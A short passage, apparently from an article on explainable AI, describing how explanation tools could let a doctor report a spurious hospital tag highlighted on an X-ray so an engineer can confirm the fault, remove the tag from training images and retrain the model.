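They also want explanation tools to specify what a user can change, who may change it and how the change reaches the model. For example, a doctor who notices a highlighted hospital tag on an X-ray usually can't retrain the model, so the doctor needs a way to report the tag to an engineer. The engineer can paste the tag onto other X-rays to confirm the fault, remove the tag from the training images, retrain the model and repeat the test.
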